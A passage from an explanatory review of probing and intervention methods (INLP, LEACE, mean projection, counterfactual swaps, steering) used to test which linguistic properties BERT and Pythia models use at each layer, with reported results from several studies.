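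They found almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it (about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.87). That calculation doesn't subtract the damage from random removal; when it is subtracted, the correlation is 0.58. Six properties are too few to establish either a correlation or its absence, so phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

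The errors after removal suggest that the method targets grammatical category. When information about coarse part of speech was removed from the representations of masked words, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before removal.

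### Removal at lower layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and let the layers above it run as usual. With the words visible, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, 41 points more than the random control. They contrast this with the early position of parts of speech in Tenney and colleagues' map. With the words masked, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read the part of speech accurately only in the upper layers.

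If removing a property from a low layer has a small effect, that doesn't show that the model ignores the property there, because later layers may restore it. With the words visible, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy in the layers above by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from higher layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46. BERT can work out a word's part of speech again from the surrounding words, or from traces that a linear method leaves behind, but after layer 11 it has only one layer left to do this. Single-layer removal is therefore biased towards late layers, much as the expected layer is biased towards early ones when most examples are easy.

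### Damage to correlated properties

Random directions are a weak control because they rarely match directions the model uses. A probe for part of speech may also rely on properties that only correlate with part of speech, and removing the probe's directions then damages those properties too. In the earlier example, suppose the first number encodes part of speech and the second encodes topic. If the two are correlated in the training data, the probe's direction may tilt from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction turns (3, 1) into (0.6, −0.8), which leaves some part-of-speech information and reverses the sign of the topic number.

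Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can tilt toward a correlated feature even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof assumes that training places the boundary between two labels as far as possible from the nearest examples. Tilting the boundary can increase this distance, so the probe can learn to use the correlated feature even though doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

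Their experiments used classifiers trained not to rely on a given property. One had to recognise contradictions between sentences without using negation words such as "nobody". Removing negation from its vectors should not have affected the classifier, but after enough rounds of INLP its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

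One response is to remove less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every label. Their method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \bar{h})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average vector, $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT-base, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360.

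The layer where removal most affected word prediction depended on the method. In the same experiment, LEACE had little effect below layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had found INLP's largest effect at layer 11, but they subtracted the effect of random removal and used a different stopping rule, either of which could explain the difference.

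*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the original top-layer tests. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of that label to the average of all the others. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing random directions instead.

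| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine parts of speech, so the original result for fine parts of speech did not hold up. This may be partly because INLP's directions overlap, so removing them eliminates fewer independent dimensions than removing the same number of random directions. In the masked version of the experiment, removing 738 INLP directions eliminated only 425 independent dimensions, whereas removing 738 random directions should eliminate about 738.

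With the two gentler methods, removing any of the three properties still had a larger effect than removing random directions, which is better evidence that BERT uses them. The effects were much smaller, though. Removing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points in the original study but by only 4 with LEACE. These results come from single runs.

LEACE is better at avoiding unnecessary damage to the vectors than at dealing with correlated properties. It makes the average vector the same for every label, so no number in the vector is correlated with the label. If determiners tend to come early in a sentence, LEACE also has to remove the part of word position that predicts whether a word is a determiner. Researchers can check for such losses by testing an ability that shouldn't depend on the removed property. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*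 (2025) did this after removing syntactic features from translation models, and found that a linear classifier could still translate individual words from the encoder's vectors almost as well as before.

Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can also apply it at every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to restore the property. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from all the layers of several decoders and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. In LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random removal had no measurable effect. In Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their overall frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the intervention had probably disrupted other computations as well.

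### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Word prediction depends on many properties at once, so a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that depends on a single property. BERT-base had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences like "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". The researchers used INLP to remove grammatical number (singular or plural) from either the subject's vector or the vector at the masked verb, one layer at a time. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in points.

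| Layer | Number removed from the subject | Number removed from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions at layers above 0 lowered performance by at most a point. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly at every layer whether a noun was singular or plural, so probe scores alone barely distinguish the layers. The interventions show that after layer 8 the model no longer uses the number information at the subject's position for this task, although a probe can still read it there.

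At the masked verb, number becomes readable over roughly the first seven layers, but removing it does almost no harm until layer 9. This is probably because BERT can copy number from other words again while that transfer is still under way. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8.

They also removed the directions for verb number from the subject and those for noun number from the masked verb, and neither change had much effect. This is a stricter control than removing random directions, because these directions carry grammatical information. The result suggests that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. It doesn't rule out damage to other properties that correlate with number specifically in nouns.

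A further experiment blocked attention instead of changing the vectors. Stopping the masked verb from attending to the subject in a range of layers lowered the score by at most about 10 points, while stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information therefore passes through other words. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect, so no one layer is responsible for the transfer.

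### Swapping one value for another

Instead of removing information about grammatical number from the model's representation, a researcher can change it from singular to plural. This is a more specific test, because a successful change should make the model produce "go" instead of "goes", while general damage should make its answers worse.

Canby, Davies and colleagues compared removal and swapping in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They checked each altered vector with two separately trained probes, one for the number of the subject and one for that of another noun near the verb. A good intervention should change the first probe's prediction and leave the second's unchanged. At the top layer, swapping along the probe directions found by INLP scored 0.83 on a measure combining both requirements, while removal along the same directions scored 0.46. The swap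 also made BERT choose the wrong verb form in nearly every sentence.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to removal. English has no nouns without number, so the checking probes' training data included nothing like a vector with number removed, and their outputs for such vectors are hard to interpret. The results by layer matter more for layer maps. Nonlinear swaps scored best in layers 1 to 9 and linear swaps in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer. A linear intervention may therefore seem to show that BERT uses number only near the top because the intervention works better in those layers.

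Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested swaps along a single direction in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their 29 tasks use pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". If $b$ and $s$ are the vectors at matching words in the two sentences, and $a$ is a probe's direction with length 1, the intervention replaces $b$ with

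$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds in favour of the second sentence's continuation. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the swap and a quarter as likely afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 16, and the score is 2.8.

In the largest model, probe directions scored 3.4 on average and random directions 0.01. The directions that a linear probe finds are therefore often ones that the model's output depends on. A method called distributed alignment search scored 10.0, but it chooses its direction by training on the model's output. It could also make the model produce "dog" or "give" in place of the grammatical continuations. After Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect on such arbitrary words, the probe led by 3.8 to 2.5. (The probe's score rose because its effect on the arbitrary words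 was sometimes negative.)

These scores are averages over all layers, using the most responsive word at each layer, so they don't show where a property matters most. Arora and colleagues followed two constructions in more detail in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. One was the choice between "any" and "some" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" or "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The swap worked at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. A layer map made only at "landed" would place the negation in the later layers, even though the model had been passing it along since the early layers.

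### Steering scored by a probe

Researchers also steer models by adding a vector meant to change a property. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani took the difference between the average vectors of two inflections, such as "-ing" and "-ed" forms, and added a multiple of it at each layer. They counted a success when their own linear classifier changed its prediction. In most models, adding five times the difference produced high success rates. They describe this as evidence that inflection is highly steerable.

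The result follows largely from the arithmetic. If $w$ is the difference between the classifier's weights for "-ing" and "-ed", adding $\lambda v$ changes its preference for "-ing" by

$$w \cdot (h + \lambda v) - w \cdot h = \lambda\, w \cdot v$$

The classifier learned to separate the two forms, so $w \cdot v$ will nearly always be positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ will change any of the classifier's answers. Adding the difference once would already move an average "-ed" vector to the average "-ing" vector, and adding it five times goes far beyond that. The calculation doesn't involve any later layer of the language model, so success rates could be high even at a layer where the model makes no use of the information about inflection.

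A separately trained probe, like those of Canby and colleagues, would show that the change isn't specific to one classifier, but it would still only measure what a probe can detect. To test whether the model uses the inflection information, Li and Subramani would have to let the model continue from the altered vector and check whether its next words change to fit the new inflection.

### When methods agree

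In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (2022), Tatsuya Aoyama and Nathan Schneider compared layers without training a probe, by examining the words that BERT predicts for a masked position at each layer. They found linguistic knowledge in much the same layers as probing studies had, although the layers differed between categories of word. This makes it less likely that the order reported in probing studies comes from probes learning their tasks from labelled data.

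Finding information in a certain order across BERT's layers doesn't show that BERT uses it in that order. BERT normally predicts words only from its top layer, so a prediction taken from layer 4, like a probe's output, is something a researcher reads out and BERT never produces on its own.

Agreement between methods is more informative when they would go wrong in different ways. Removing part of speech had the largest effect at layer 11 both with INLP, in Elazar and colleagues' study, and with LEACE, but both methods favour late layers because they let later layers repair the damage. Lasri and colleagues' two methods are a stronger combination. Removing number from the subject can damage correlated properties, while blocking attention to the subject leaves its vector intact but also cuts off its meaning. Removal stopped mattering after layer 8, and blocking attention did the most harm over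 layers 2 to 8. These different errors are unlikely to produce that match by accident, so the results are good evidence that BERT-base passes on the subject's number by about layer 8, at least for subject–verb agreement in English.
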